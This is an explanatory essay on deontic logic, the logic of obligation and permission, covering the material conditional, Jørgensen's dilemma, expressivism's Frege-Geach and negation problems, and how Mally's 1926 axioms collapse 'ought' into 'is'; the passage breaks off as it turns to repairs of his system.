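# The logic of "ought": whether obligations imply one another, and what that means for norms given to machines

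## What is a logic of "ought"?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies which sentences about what ought to be, or may be, follow from which others. Its name comes from the Greek *déon*, meaning what is binding or proper. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926, and the subject became an established field after the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright took it up in 1951. Such reasoning matters in practice in morality, law, the running of organisations and security systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006).

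If you ought to return a friend's car by noon, then you ought to return it. Hardly anyone would object to that inference. Now suppose a man ought to visit his sick father. He cannot visit a sick father unless his father is sick, so by what looks like the same reasoning, his father ought to be sick. Almost everyone objects to that conclusion, yet both inferences have the same form: something ought to be, it cannot be without some further thing, and so the further thing ought to be as well. A law that allows the inference about the car therefore seems to allow the one about the father. A logic of "ought" needs either a law that separates them or an explanation of why the conclusion about the father is less absurd than it sounds. Stephen Langton (1150–1228) put the puzzle in terms of what the man wills, and Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, restate it with "ought".

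### The vocabulary of elementary logic

Nearly all the systems proposed since 1926 build on propositional logic, which treats whole sentences as units. A letter such as p stands for any sentence that is true or false, such as "the car is back by noon". The sentence ¬p ("not p") is true exactly when p is false, p & q ("p and q") when both parts are true, and p ∨ q ("p or q") when at least one is. These operators are truth-functional, which means that the truth or falsity of the parts determines that of the whole. The word "necessarily" is not truth-functional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives the example that 2 + 2 = 4 and that someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia. Both are true, but only the first is necessarily true.

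"Ought" is not truth-functional, meaning that whether it ought to be that p does not depend only on whether p is true. A truth-functional operator on a single sentence can do one of four things: keep the sentence's truth value, reverse it, always give "true" or always give "false". "It ought to be that p" would then be equivalent to p, equivalent to not-p, true for every p or false for every p. None of these is an acceptable account of duty, though Mally's system turned out to imply the first, that something ought to be so if and only if it is so.

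The material conditional, p → q, is the connective that causes the most trouble. It is the "if p then q" of elementary logic, false when p (the antecedent) is true and q (the consequent) is false, and true otherwise.

| p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

An example supports this table. The statement "if it's a square, it has four sides", said of a hidden figure, is true whether the figure is a square, a rectangle or a triangle, and those cases match the three rows marked true. If the truth of a conditional depends only on the truth of its parts, every conditional must be true in those rows.

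A truth-functional conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" is therefore true for anyone who leaves the wire alone, even if the wire is dead. So is "if you touch that wire, you will turn into a swan". Gottlob Frege made this conditional part of modern logic in 1879 for use in mathematics, where this odd result causes little trouble. It causes more in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of a voter who thinks the Republicans will probably lose. That voter may still reject the claim that, if they win, they will double income tax. On the truth-functional reading the voter is inconsistent, because anyone who thinks the antecedent is probably false must also think the conditional is probably true.

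The material conditional still has defenders. If you know only that at least one of two balls in a bag is red, you may conclude that if one isn't red, the other is. The material conditional allows that conclusion, but stronger readings of "if" do not. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) adds an argument from scientific tests. When two effects share a cause, such as a rash and a fever from the same infection, "if there is a rash, there is a fever" expresses a correlation and stays true of a patient who has no rash.

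The material conditional "if p, then q" works well enough for recording that p never happens without q, but it works much less well for duties. "If you steal, you ought to give back what you took" sounds like a reasonable rule. Read as material conditionals, however, both this rule and "if you steal, you ought to steal again" are true of anyone who doesn't steal. Almost all deontic logicians now agree that some conditional duties need a different "if".

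A conditional can be true without its first part implying its second. "If it is raining, Paris is the capital of France" is true by the truth table, but the rain has nothing to do with which city is the capital. One sentence logically implies another only when no possible circumstances would make the first true and the second false. An argument is *valid* when its premises together imply its conclusion, and a formula is valid when it is true whatever its letters stand for, as p ∨ ¬p is. Sentences are *consistent* when they can all be true together. In classical logic, inconsistent premises imply every sentence, since no circumstances make all the premises true and the conclusion false. This becomes a serious problem when obligations conflict.

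Logicians also study the same facts through proofs. An *axiom* is a formula they accept at the outset, and a *theorem* is any formula they can derive from the axioms by fixed rules. The chief rule is modus ponens, which leads from p and p → q to q. A proof in *Propositional Logic*, an online primer, starts from the premise p, adds the axiom p → (q → p), and derives q → p. So if a sentence is true, every conditional that ends in it is also true, which is a companion to the oddity about false antecedents. The proof uses only one axiom, and that axiom looks harmless. Deontic logicians add an operator for "ought" and some axioms about it, and they judge each axiom largely by the theorems it produces.

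### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Let Op mean "it ought to be that p" and Pp "it is permitted that p". Either is enough to define the other, and prohibition as well. *Deontic Logic* (von Wright 1956, a reprint of the 1951 paper) begins with permission. Theft is not permitted, so it is forbidden. Disobeying the law is forbidden, so obeying it is obligatory. In a smoking compartment one may smoke and may also refrain, so smoking there is neither obligatory nor forbidden. Most later logicians begin with O and arrive at the same scheme, which matches the older scheme for necessity line by line.

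| Status of p | In terms of O | In terms of P | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Op | ¬P¬p | necessary |
| Permitted | ¬O¬p | Pp | possible |
| Forbidden | O¬p | ¬Pp | impossible |
| Optional | ¬Op & ¬O¬p | Pp & P¬p | neither necessary nor impossible |

The match has a long history. In eleventh-century Córdoba, the jurist Ibn Ḥazm paired the obligatory with the necessary, the permissible with the possible, and the forbidden with the impossible (Rahman, Zidani and Young 2022, *Ibn Ḥazm on Heteronomous Imperatives*). European logicians used the equivalences in the table in the fourteenth century. Leibniz later defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a virtuous person and the permitted as what is possible for one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* presents these definitions alongside their modern descendants.

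On the traditional view, everything is also either obligatory, optional or forbidden, and never more than one of these. Everything trivially fits at least one category, since "optional" means "neither obligatory nor forbidden", but it is a real assumption that nothing fits two. This assumption amounts to ¬(Op & O¬p), meaning that a sentence and its negation never both ought to be true. Von Wright defended it by arguing that, in ordinary language, we would refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. Perhaps we would, but people do promise one friend that they will come and another that they will stay away, and they seem to owe something to both.

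Defining "permitted" as "not forbidden" also means that anything the rules don't address is permitted. Before any law dealt with websites storing people's search data, the scheme would have counted the practice as permitted, though a lawyer might call the question undecided. Volunteering for a dangerous rescue may be optional, but it still matters whether someone does it, so "optional" does not mean "indifferent", the word von Wright used for it.

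The English word "ought" also doesn't match O exactly. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice. But if "can" means "it is permitted" and "ought" means O, the advice is a contradiction according to the table, because permission to skip is the absence of any obligation to attend. In English, permission to skip rules out "you *must* attend", but "ought" is weaker than "must". Most deontic logicians nonetheless read O as both "ought" and "must". Hilpinen and McNamara mostly do the same in their survey, though they admit that the words are often not interchangeable in ordinary speech.

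### Where "ought" parts from "must be so"

Obligation resembles necessity in structure, but not every law of necessity holds for obligation. Whatever is necessarily so is in fact so, whereas what ought to be so may not be, because people break their duties. The law that whatever happens is possible also has no counterpart, since plenty of things happen that are not permitted. A logic of "ought" must therefore allow Op and ¬p to be true together, or we could not use it to describe a wrong.

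What remains after this subtraction? Some truths about obligation are logical truths for dull reasons. "If returning the car is obligatory and it is raining, then returning the car is obligatory" would hold for any sentences at all. Von Wright thought that there were also logical truths peculiar to obligation, and that these were what made the subject interesting. His example concerns commitment. One act commits us to another when doing the first without the second is forbidden, as giving a promise commits us to keeping it. Suppose now that we ought to do the first act. Then, von Wright held, we ought to do the second. In symbols:

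(Op & O(p → q)) → Oq

Propositional logic alone cannot prove that Op and O(p → q) together imply Oq, since it treats the three formulas as unrelated units. Von Wright found the inference intuitively obvious. It is a good candidate for the kind of law a logic of "ought" needs, but it has met more objections than its apparent obviousness would suggest.

Oughts also differ in whether they concern states of affairs or actions. "There ought to be no past injustice" is about what should be the case, even though nobody can now do anything about it. "Jane ought to light the candle" is about what a particular person should do. Philosophers call these the ought-to-be and the ought-to-do. Mally's logic was about states of affairs, and von Wright's first system was about kinds of act, such as theft or smoking. The two oughts can require different things of the same person. If Jane ought not to light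 the candle, she does her duty by leaving it alone, but if she ought to see to it that the candle stays unlit, she may have to lock it away from everyone else. Theories of agency try to explain how the two oughts are related.

### Two questions about the laws

One question that runs through the history of deontic logic is whether "B ought to be" ever follows from "A ought to be" as strictly as conclusions follow in ordinary logic, and if so, by which rules. The cases of the car and the sick father make it hard to answer with a plain yes or no. The answer matters to builders of artificial agents, because a machine that is to obey stated norms must work out what they require in situations their authors never described.

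The other question is whether such laws can be stated without mentioning what anyone desires. Early work on obligation already involved desire or something close to it. Langton's example was about willing, and Mally meant his logic of "ought" to serve as a logic of willing too. Ibn Ḥazm defined an obligatory action as one that brings a reward for doing it and a sanction for not doing it. Rahman and colleagues call norms of this kind heteronomous imperatives, after Kant's term for commands to act well for the sake of some benefit, and a benefit matters to people who want it. Leibniz's definition mentions only what is necessary or possible for a virtuous person, but he also required that person to be benevolent towards everyone else, and benevolence is at least partly a matter of what one wants for other people.

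## Can "ought" sentences imply one another if they are neither true nor false?

Because logicians define implication in terms of truth and falsity, a logic of "ought" is in trouble before anyone has proposed a single law. Many philosophers hold that norms, like commands, are neither true nor false. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the difficulty in an article of 1937–38, and his countryman Alf Ross named it Jørgensen's dilemma. It consists of three claims that cannot all be correct:

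1. Only sentences that can be true or false can serve as premises or conclusions of a logical inference.
2. Commands and norms are neither true nor false.
3. Some commands and norms follow logically from others.

The definition of implication supports the first claim. The second seems right because a person who hears "Close the door!" can obey or refuse, but cannot sensibly answer "That's false". For the third, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* gives this example:

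- Keep your promises!
- This is a promise of yours.
- Therefore, keep this promise!

The conclusion looks as inescapable as that of any argument about facts.

### Obedience in place of truth

Perhaps valid inference can preserve something other than truth. In 1939, Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey suggested satisfaction. A command is satisfied if what it orders is the case. "Keep this promise!" then follows from the premises because nobody could satisfy the general command while breaking this promise. Jørgensen's preferred method gives the same results. Hilpinen (2006) explains in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* that Jørgensen split a command into a factor indicating that something is commanded and a factor describing what is commanded. Ordinary logic then applies only to the descriptions. R. M. Hare later made a similar division and concluded that commands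 need no special logic.

The method does not work for every expression that contains a description. Someone may doubt that a friend is staying with his sister in San Francisco without doubting that he is in San Francisco, although the first description implies the second. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, uses this example to ask why the method should work any better for commands. Hansen also points out that whenever "Close the door!" is satisfied, the door is closed. By the satisfaction test, the command therefore implies that the door is closed. The test is a good guide to what happens when people obey, but it does not show what anyone has ordered.

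In Hare's example, an officer travelling from London to Edinburgh is ordered "Go via Coldstream or Berwick!" and later "Don't go via Coldstream!" Together these orders seem to imply "Go via Berwick!", and the inference passes the satisfaction test. But so does the step from "Post the letter!" to "Post the letter or burn it!", an example that Ross published in 1941, since posting the letter satisfies both. If a landslide blocks the Coldstream road, the officer should follow the first order by going via Berwick. If a strike makes it impossible to post the letter, the same reasoning from the derived order would require burning it, which is absurd. So a derived command cannot always be used to decide what to do in the way that a command somebody gave can.

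Ross also considered replacing truth with validity, meaning that a norm exists or is in force. One norm would then follow from another if it had to be in force whenever the other was. The legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik objected that Jesus said "love your neighbour" but never said "love Mr. X". If a norm is in force only when someone has issued it, the second norm is not in force, even if Mr. X is a neighbour. Otherwise, we need to know how a norm can be in force without being issued, which is much of what a logic of norms was meant to explain.

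### Norms and reports of norms

Another reply applies truth to reports of norms rather than to the norms themselves. An official who says "You may park here for one hour" can create a norm by granting permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports an existing one. Such a report is called a norm-proposition, and it is true or false. Von Wright drew this distinction in 1963, and the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made it central to their work.

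This would solve Jørgensen's problem if reports of norms obeyed the same logic as the norms themselves. Alchourrón and Bulygin argued that they do not. A legislator can enact one rule requiring p and another requiring not-p. The reports that the code requires p and that it requires not-p are then both true, and so consistent, even though the norms conflict. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken attribute to Alchourrón the point that it should be possible to describe an inconsistent system of norms consistently. The traditional assumption that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden may therefore hold for norms but not for reports of them.

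The reply also has a gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Suppose a code requires p and requires q. Does it require p & q? If a code requires only what its text states, the answer may be no, and very little will follow from any code. If it also requires what follows from its text, we are back to asking how one norm follows from another. Input/output logic is an attempt to fill the gap by computing obligations from norms without giving the norms truth values. Hansen accepts the reply and goes further, concluding that there is no logic of imperatives and that a logic of reports is enough to explain how people reason with imperatives.

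### Norms that are true after all

Hilpinen rejects the claim that norms lack truth values. When an official with the right authority says "You are hereby required to close the door", the utterance creates the requirement and so makes itself true. A passer-by who reports the requirement expresses the same proposition. The only difference is what makes it true, which is the utterance itself in the official's case and the existing rules in the passer-by's.

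Hilpinen borrows from David Lewis and Hans Kamp the idea that an order removes options from the permissible ones and a permission adds some. If an authority orders p, only options that include p remain. If it then orders q, every remaining option includes both, so p & q is required. This explains how orders from a single authority can imply further obligations if the orders are consistent, and how people could have a duty to love Mr. X that nobody ever stated. It works badly when a legislator orders both p and not-p, because no permissible option remains.

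Against views of this kind, Hansen argues that if every seriously meant command is true, any such command follows from any other. That does not seem to follow. Even if two commands are both true because a speaker gave both, the speaker could have given one without the other, and implication depends on such possibilities. A harder problem is that the account suits orders and statutes, but it is unclear whose utterance would make it true that stealing is wrong.

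Moral realists think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone commands. The philosopher Georges Kalinowski noted that people ordinarily call it true that slander is prohibited, and would still do so if a legislator proclaimed the opposite. Hansen replies that these people are confusing truth with a norm's recognition in their society. Yet people who would defy their own legislators on this point seem to mean more than that their society recognizes the norm. If realism is right, moral norms can be premises and conclusions in the ordinary way. However, realism does not make commands such as "Close the door!" true or false, and Kalinowski agreed that imperatives in the strict sense are neither.

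### The Frege-Geach problem

Expressivists deny that moral sentences describe moral facts. They hold that such sentences express attitudes, for example disapproval. On A. J. Ayer's early version of this view, according to Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, "stealing money is wrong" is closer in meaning to "dammit, stealing money!" than to "stealing money is common". In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle independently asked what becomes of the attitude when a moral sentence is part of a longer one. Geach's example was an argument of this kind:

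- Lying is wrong.
- If lying is wrong, it is wrong to get your little brother to lie.
- So it is wrong to get your little brother to lie.

Someone can sincerely assert the second line without disapproving of lying, just as someone can say "if stealing is wrong, he will be punished" while having no view about stealing. If "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in the first line and another in the second, so the argument would rest on an ambiguity. The problem is partly named after Frege because Geach relied on Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the act of asserting it.

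Hare's answer, which later expressivists adopted, was that the meaning of a complex sentence can depend on the meanings of its parts without the speaker holding every attitude the parts would express on their own. This is reasonable, but expressivists must then say which attitude each complex sentence expresses and show that valid arguments are still valid on their account.

In 1984, Simon Blackburn proposed that the conditional in the second line of Geach's argument expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. It expresses approval of letting disapproval of lying be followed by disapproval of getting one's brother to lie. A person who accepts both premises but does not disapprove of getting the brother to lie has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility". Critics answered that this is a fault in the person rather than a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding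 Problem Response Strategies* compares it to saying "It is raining but I don't believe that it is", which is very odd to assert, though both halves could be true. If a clash of attitudes were enough for inconsistency, "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" might also have to count as a contradiction.

### The negation problem

The word "not" turned out to be at least as hard to explain as "if". Nicholas Unwin observed that "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong", but in only two in "Jon disapproves of stealing".

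| Jon's opinion | The same opinion as disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong | Jon disapproves of stealing |
| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of stealing |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong | Jon disapproves of not stealing |

The three negative opinions are different. If Jon has never considered whether stealing is wrong, he does not think that it is wrong. If he thinks that stealing is not wrong, he considers it permissible. If he thinks that not stealing is wrong, he considers stealing a duty.

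Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, proves that the missing entry cannot be disapproval of some other thing. Suppose "stealing is not wrong" expressed disapproval of x. To explain why this contradicts "stealing is wrong", x would have to be incompatible with stealing. Likewise, if "not stealing is not wrong" expressed disapproval of y, y would have to be incompatible with not stealing. But then x and y would be incompatible, and the two sentences would contradict each other. They don't, because when an act is optional, neither doing it nor not doing it is wrong.

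Expressivists therefore added a second attitude. In 1988 Blackburn included tolerance, so that "stealing is not wrong" expresses tolerance of stealing. Expressivists then had to explain why a person cannot consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same thing. Believing p conflicts with believing not-p because both are the same attitude, held toward incompatible contents. This explanation does not cover tolerance and disapproval, which are different attitudes toward the same content. Schroeder objects that expressivists assumed the conflict they had to explain.

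Allan Gibbard's 2003 version uses imaginary "hyperplanners", who have decided every question of what to do. The set of hyperplanners who think stealing is wrong represents the opinion that it is wrong, and the set of all the others represents the opinion that it is not. The advantage of using sets is that they obey the laws of classical logic, but they only show which states of mind conflict, without explaining why. Gibbard's hyperplanners also decide for or against every act, so any who do not reject stealing plan to steal. The opinion that stealing is permissible then becomes the opinion that it is a duty. James Dreier fixed this second problem by letting hyperplanners be indifferent between options, which is different from being undecided, but this still did not explain why attitudes conflict.

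Schroeder's own solution is to divide disapproval into a general favourable attitude, which he calls "being for", and a relation such as blaming. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong is for blaming people for stealing, and someone who thinks it is not wrong is for *not* blaming them. This creates the missing place for "not", and the two judgments now conflict because they take the same attitude towards incompatible contents, as conflicting beliefs do. Schroeder has to assume that it is inconsistent to be for both p and not-p, just as it is inconsistent to intend both.

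The same device makes Geach's argument valid. Let a stand for blaming people for lying and b for blaming them for getting their little brothers to lie. The first premise expresses being for a. If we read the second as a material conditional, it expresses being for ¬a ∨ b. Denying the conclusion expresses being for ¬b. Nobody can do a, ¬a ∨ b and ¬b together, so anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion is inconsistent.

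The solution is harder to defend when moral and factual sentences mix. "Stealing is wrong and grass is green" contradicts both "stealing is not wrong" and "grass is not green". If moral sentences express being for and factual ones express belief, no single attitude explains both contradictions. Schroeder concludes that expressivists must analyse belief itself as a kind of being for. He is not an expressivist, and thinks that commitments like this make the view less plausible. Sinclair (2011), in *Moral expressivism and sentential negation*, disputes that expressivists must accept this analysis. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* attributes the difficulty not to expressivism but to quantifiers, words like "all" and "some", hidden in the meanings of "required", "permitted" and "forbidden".

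### How much truth a logic of "ought" needs

Minimalists about truth hold that to call "stealing is wrong" true is merely to affirm that stealing is wrong. An expressivist who agrees can call moral sentences true and apply the usual truth tables. Dreier tested this with an invented word, "hiyo", which speakers use to get someone's attention. "Bob is hiyo" is grammatical, and a minimalist can say that it is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. But we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about" means. Philosophers still disagree about how much more than minimal truth is needed.

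A logic of "ought" needs at least two things. Valid arguments must preserve some status from premises to conclusion, whether or not we call it truth, and "not", "and" and "if" must work in sentences that combine duties with facts. Von Wright saw the difficulty of the second in his Gifford Lectures, published as *Norm and Action*, where he asked whether these words keep their ordinary meaning when they join prescriptions. Without an answer, we could not reason from "if it rains, you ought to close the window".

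The logic does not require deciding what makes an "ought" sentence true. A realist may say that moral facts determine the permissible options, and a lawyer may say that statutes do, but both can call p obligatory when every permissible option includes it. Realism also does not settle which laws of the logic are correct. A realist who is certain that a man ought to visit his sick father must still decide whether it follows that the father ought to be sick. In 1926, Mally took it for granted that "ought" sentences can be true. Hansen notes that Mally's formula !A stands for the assertion or assumption that A ought to be, not for a command.

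## Why did the first formal system make "ought" the same as "is"?

Mally took "ought" sentences to be true or false, so he could apply the propositional logic of his day to them directly. He added five laws about "ought", each of which sounds reasonable when put into words. Together they imply that something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case. If that were right, every burglary that happened ought to have happened, and nobody would ever have failed in a duty.

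### An exact ethics

Ernst Mally (1879–1944) studied philosophy, mathematics and physics at the University of Graz under the philosopher Alexius Meinong. He served in the Austrian army from 1915 to 1918 and took over Meinong's chair in 1925, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mally* (2005). He was a German nationalist from his schooldays, and his sympathy for National Socialism influenced some of the writings that came after his work on "ought".

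Mally published the first formal system in 1926 in *Grundgesetze des Sollens* ("The Basic Laws of Ought"), subtitled "Elements of the Logic of Willing". In the preface, he explained that everybody was using the word "self-determination" in 1919 and that he had wanted to understand it clearly. He soon ran into the obscurity of "ought", which he considered the basic concept of all ethics. He thought that ethics could build on this concept only once a system of axioms had made it precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* notes that more than half of the book is about the "exact system of pure ethics" that he wanted to build on these axioms. Lisanyuk's *Deontic 'cocktail' according to E. Mally's receipt* puts the logic itself at about fifteen pages, with another fifteen for the theorems.

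Mally took the rest of his logic from *Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Its "if" is the material conditional, which causes most of his difficulties.

### The five laws

Mally's letters A, B and C stand for states of affairs. He wrote "A ought to be" as !A, which means the same as OA. He also had a sign for "A requires B", which he defined as A → OB, meaning that if A is the case, then B ought to be. He used U for "the unconditionally obligatory", a state of affairs that ought to be whatever the circumstances. His laws, with ↔ for "if and only if", are as follows.

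| Law | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| I | If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C | ((A → OB) & (B → C)) → (A → OC) |
| II | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C together | ((A → OB) & (A → OC)) → (A → O(B & C)) |
| III | A requires B if and only if it ought to be that if A, then B | (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B) |
| IV | The unconditionally obligatory ought to be | OU |
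| V | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation | ¬(U → O¬U) |

Law I reflects Mally's view that if something ought to be, its consequences ought to be too. He also believed that willing something involves willing its consequences, though wishing for it does not. In support, he observed that when our actions have a result we didn't want, we naturally apologize by saying that we didn't know it would happen but should have thought of it.

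Mally regarded Law II as almost trivial. It is hard to object to if obligations never conflict, and he seems to have assumed that they don't.

His reason for Law III was technical. Some proofs become easier if we can exchange "if A, then B ought to be" for "it ought to be that if A, then B". He doesn't seem to have noticed that the exchange might be wrong.

The first three laws establish only that if one thing ought to be, another ought to be too. They would hold even if nothing ought to be, so Mally added Law IV to guarantee that something ought to be. He wrote it as "there is a U such that U ought to be". But everywhere else he uses U as the name of one particular state of affairs, so later logicians have shortened the law to OU.

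Law V excludes contradictory obligations. Mally knew that people issue contradictory norms and make contradictory judgments. He held that no rational "ought" could correspond to such a norm, just as no fact corresponds to such a judgment.

### The thief and the fire alarm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Law I. Suppose that if John has stolen, he ought to be in jail, and that he is so ill that if he is in jail, he will die. Law I then implies that if John has stolen, he ought to die. Someone could accept both premises and be horrified by this conclusion.

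Mally's formula doesn't allow him to set the death aside as an accident of John's health and count only the consequences that truly belong to being in jail. The "implies" in Law I is a material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true, even if the two are unconnected. If John has stolen and got away, "John is in jail" is false, so "if John is in jail, the town hall is on fire" is true, and by Law I the town hall ought to be on fire. If John is in jail and the town hall happens to be on fire, the conditional is true because its consequent is true, and again the town hall ought to be on fire.

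Law I therefore has two general consequences. If anything ought to be the case, then every fact ought to be the case. And if something that ought to be the case is not, then everything ought to be the case.

Law III fails for a related reason. Suppose an office fire alarm stays silent all day. "If the alarm rings, everyone ought to stay at their desks" (A → OB) is then true as a material conditional, because the alarm doesn't ring. By Law III, it ought to be that if the alarm rings, everyone stays at their desks (O(A → B)). But the office may well have a rule that requires the opposite, and that rule doesn't depend on whether the alarm rings today, so the alarm's silence should not make O(A → B) true.

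Both formulas are natural ways to write a conditional duty, and logicians have argued since the 1960s about which is better. Each has serious problems of its own. Mally's Law III makes them equivalent, so his system has the problems of both.

### The proof of the collapse

A simpler form of Law I makes the proof easier to follow. If B ought to be, and B implies C, then C ought to be:

(OB & (B → C)) → OC

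Mally derived this as his sixth theorem. It follows from Law I when OB replaces A. The first condition becomes OB → OB, which is trivially true, and the conclusion becomes OB → OC.

Now take any fact A, for instance that somebody burgled a house last night. The proof that A ought to be has four steps.

1. A is the case. (This is the assumption.)
2. U → A, because a material conditional with a true consequent is true.
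3. OU, by Law IV.
4. OA, by Law I, since U ought to be and U implies A.

So A → OA holds for every A: what is, ought to be.

For the other direction, suppose that A ought to be the case but is not, as when someone ought to have returned a car but kept it.

1. OA and ¬A. (This is the assumption.)
2. A → ¬U, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.
3. O¬U, by Law I, since A ought to be and A implies ¬U.
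4. U → O¬U, because its consequent is true. In Mally's terms, U requires its own negation.
5. Law V rules this out, so the assumption was wrong.

Therefore, if A ought to be the case, then A is the case (OA → A). Together with the converse, A → OA, this gives A ↔ OA, which logicians call the *deontic collapse*.

The assumption in the second proof describes an ordinary broken promise, but Mally's laws treat it as a contradiction. This is because, as with the escaped thief, one unfulfilled obligation makes everything obligatory, including ¬U, and Law V forbids that.

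The material conditional also distorts Law V. In words, the law only excludes a contradictory demand. But a material conditional is false only if its antecedent is true, so denying U → O¬U implies that U is true. Mally's formula thus commits him to the claim that the unconditionally obligatory is the case, which nobody would read into his words.

Centrone showed that replacing Law V with the obvious correction, ¬O¬U ("it is not the case that U ought not to be"), makes no difference if the other laws stay. Laws I and IV already imply that what is, ought to be. If ¬U were a fact, it would therefore be obligatory, contradicting the corrected law. So U must be the case, and the original Law V follows.

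### What surprised Mally

Mally came close to the formula A ↔ OA but never wrote it down. He called thirteen of his thirty-five numbered theorems *befremdlich* (strange or surprising). Several of these concern a tautology, a sentence true in all circumstances, such as "it is raining or it isn't". Mally consistently read more into these theorems than the formulas contain.

| What the formula means | How Mally read it |
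|---|---|
| A tautology ought to be | The facts ought to be |
| If A requires B, then A requires a tautology | If A requires B, then A requires everything that is the case |
| If A requires a contradiction, A requires everything, and vice versa | If A requires B and B is not the case, A requires everything |
| U does not imply a contradiction | Everything obligatory is the case |
| U is equivalent to a tautology | To be obligatory is to be the case |

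The formulas in the left column are mostly dull. It may be odd to say that "it is raining or it isn't" ought to be so, but it is harmless because nobody could make it otherwise. The readings in the right column are alarming. Lokhorst and Goble (2004), in *Mally's Deontic Logic*, call Mally's reasons for surprise "puzzling if not confused". Still, his readings follow in his system once Law I is applied to the formulas, so he correctly sensed what his laws implied but attached those implications to the wrong formulas.

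Mally also overlooked how strange some of his theorems were. Theorem 24 is "A requires A". By his definition of "requires", this means A → OA, or "if A is the case, then A ought to be". He did not count this theorem as strange, although two theorems earlier he had been surprised by the same claim, that the facts ought to be. He also derived the theorem that the unconditionally forbidden requires itself, and found it less strange than the more general theorem it came from, because one might use it to justify retaliation and revenge.

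Mally kept his axioms and argued that he had discovered a special concept, "correct willing" or "willing in accordance with the facts", which readers should not confuse with obligation in the ordinary sense. The theorems would then be true of that concept. But a concept that applies to every fact and to nothing else cannot be used to criticise any fact or to recommend one action over another, so it is hard to see how it could be the foundation of an ethics.

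### Menger's criticism

The book met with little enthusiasm. John Laird, reviewing it the year it appeared, called Mally's deductions "frequently so amazingly obtuse and irrelevant" that quoting one or two would show how far Mally had strayed from his task. But Laird did not identify the collapse.

In 1939, the mathematician Karl Menger proved A ↔ OA from Mally's axioms, in a paper where he went on to propose a logic of wishes and commands. He pointed out that the sign for "ought" is then superfluous, because we can insert or delete it anywhere in any formula without changing the formula's truth value.

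Menger also showed that the collapse contradicts Mally's own remarks. Mally had rightly said that being obliged to do one of two things differs from being obliged to do the first or being obliged to do the second. A guest who ought to bring wine or a dessert need not be obliged to bring either one in particular. In Mally's system, however, the guest will bring one of them, because whatever ought to be the case is the case. The guest was then obliged to bring that particular item, because whatever is the case ought to be.

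Almost all deontic logicians have accepted Menger's verdict. They now require, at a minimum, that a logic of "ought" prove neither A → OA nor OA → A. When Menger reprinted his paper as *A Logic of the Doubtful on Optative and Imperative Logic* (1979), he wrote that he was including it "despite its obvious shortcomings".

### Which laws are to blame?

The proofs above use Laws I, IV and V. Centrone (2013), in *Notes on Mally's Deontic Logic and the Collapse of Seinsollen and Sein*, worked out more exactly which laws produce each half of the collapse.

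| Half of the collapse | Laws that suffice | Laws that do not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| What is, ought to be (A → OA) | I and IV, or I and III | I, II and V |
| What ought to be, is (OA → A) | I and V | I, II, III and IV |

None of these proofs uses Law II. They do use Laws IV and V, but on their own those two laws only make U obligatory and rule out an obligation to the contrary. The problem therefore probably lies in Law I or Law III. Dropping Law III would not have saved the system, because Laws I, IV and V are enough to produce the whole collapse.

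It would be wrong to acquit Law III, though. The proof of A → OA from Laws I and III goes like this.

1. OA → OA, which is trivial.
2. O(OA → A), by Law III. It ought to be that if A ought to be, then A is so.
3. O(A → A), by Law I. The sentence A → A is a logical truth, so everything implies it, including OA → A.
4. A → OA, by Law III in the other direction.

The last step goes from "it ought to be that if A, then A", which is empty, to "if A, then A ought to be", which is absurd. Unlike the earlier proof, this one does not depend on a coincidence such as John's illness. It applies Law I only to an implication whose conclusion is a logical truth, so a stricter reading of "implies" in that law would not by itself block the proof.

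Commentators disagree about what Mally meant by "implies". Lokhorst and Goble suspect that he confused the material conditional with entailment. His Law I is plausible if "implies" means entailment, but his formula used the material conditional. Lisanyuk objects that it is unfair to say Mally simply built on classical logic. Mally distinguished his own logic of objects from the "logistic" of Whitehead and Russell, and he distinguished "A implies B" from "A demands B". She thinks his mistake was to put both relations into one system and apply the patterns of implication to demands.

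Even if Lisanyuk is right about Mally's intentions, his axioms still make "ought" the same as "is". She reports that Mally explained "implies" by saying that every state of affairs implies any actual one, and that a state of affairs that doesn't obtain implies anything. The proof of the collapse relies on these two features of the material conditional.

### Changing the underlying logic

Menger thought Mally failed partly because he relied on a logic with only two truth values. One way to repair the system is therefore to keep all five laws and change the underlying logic.

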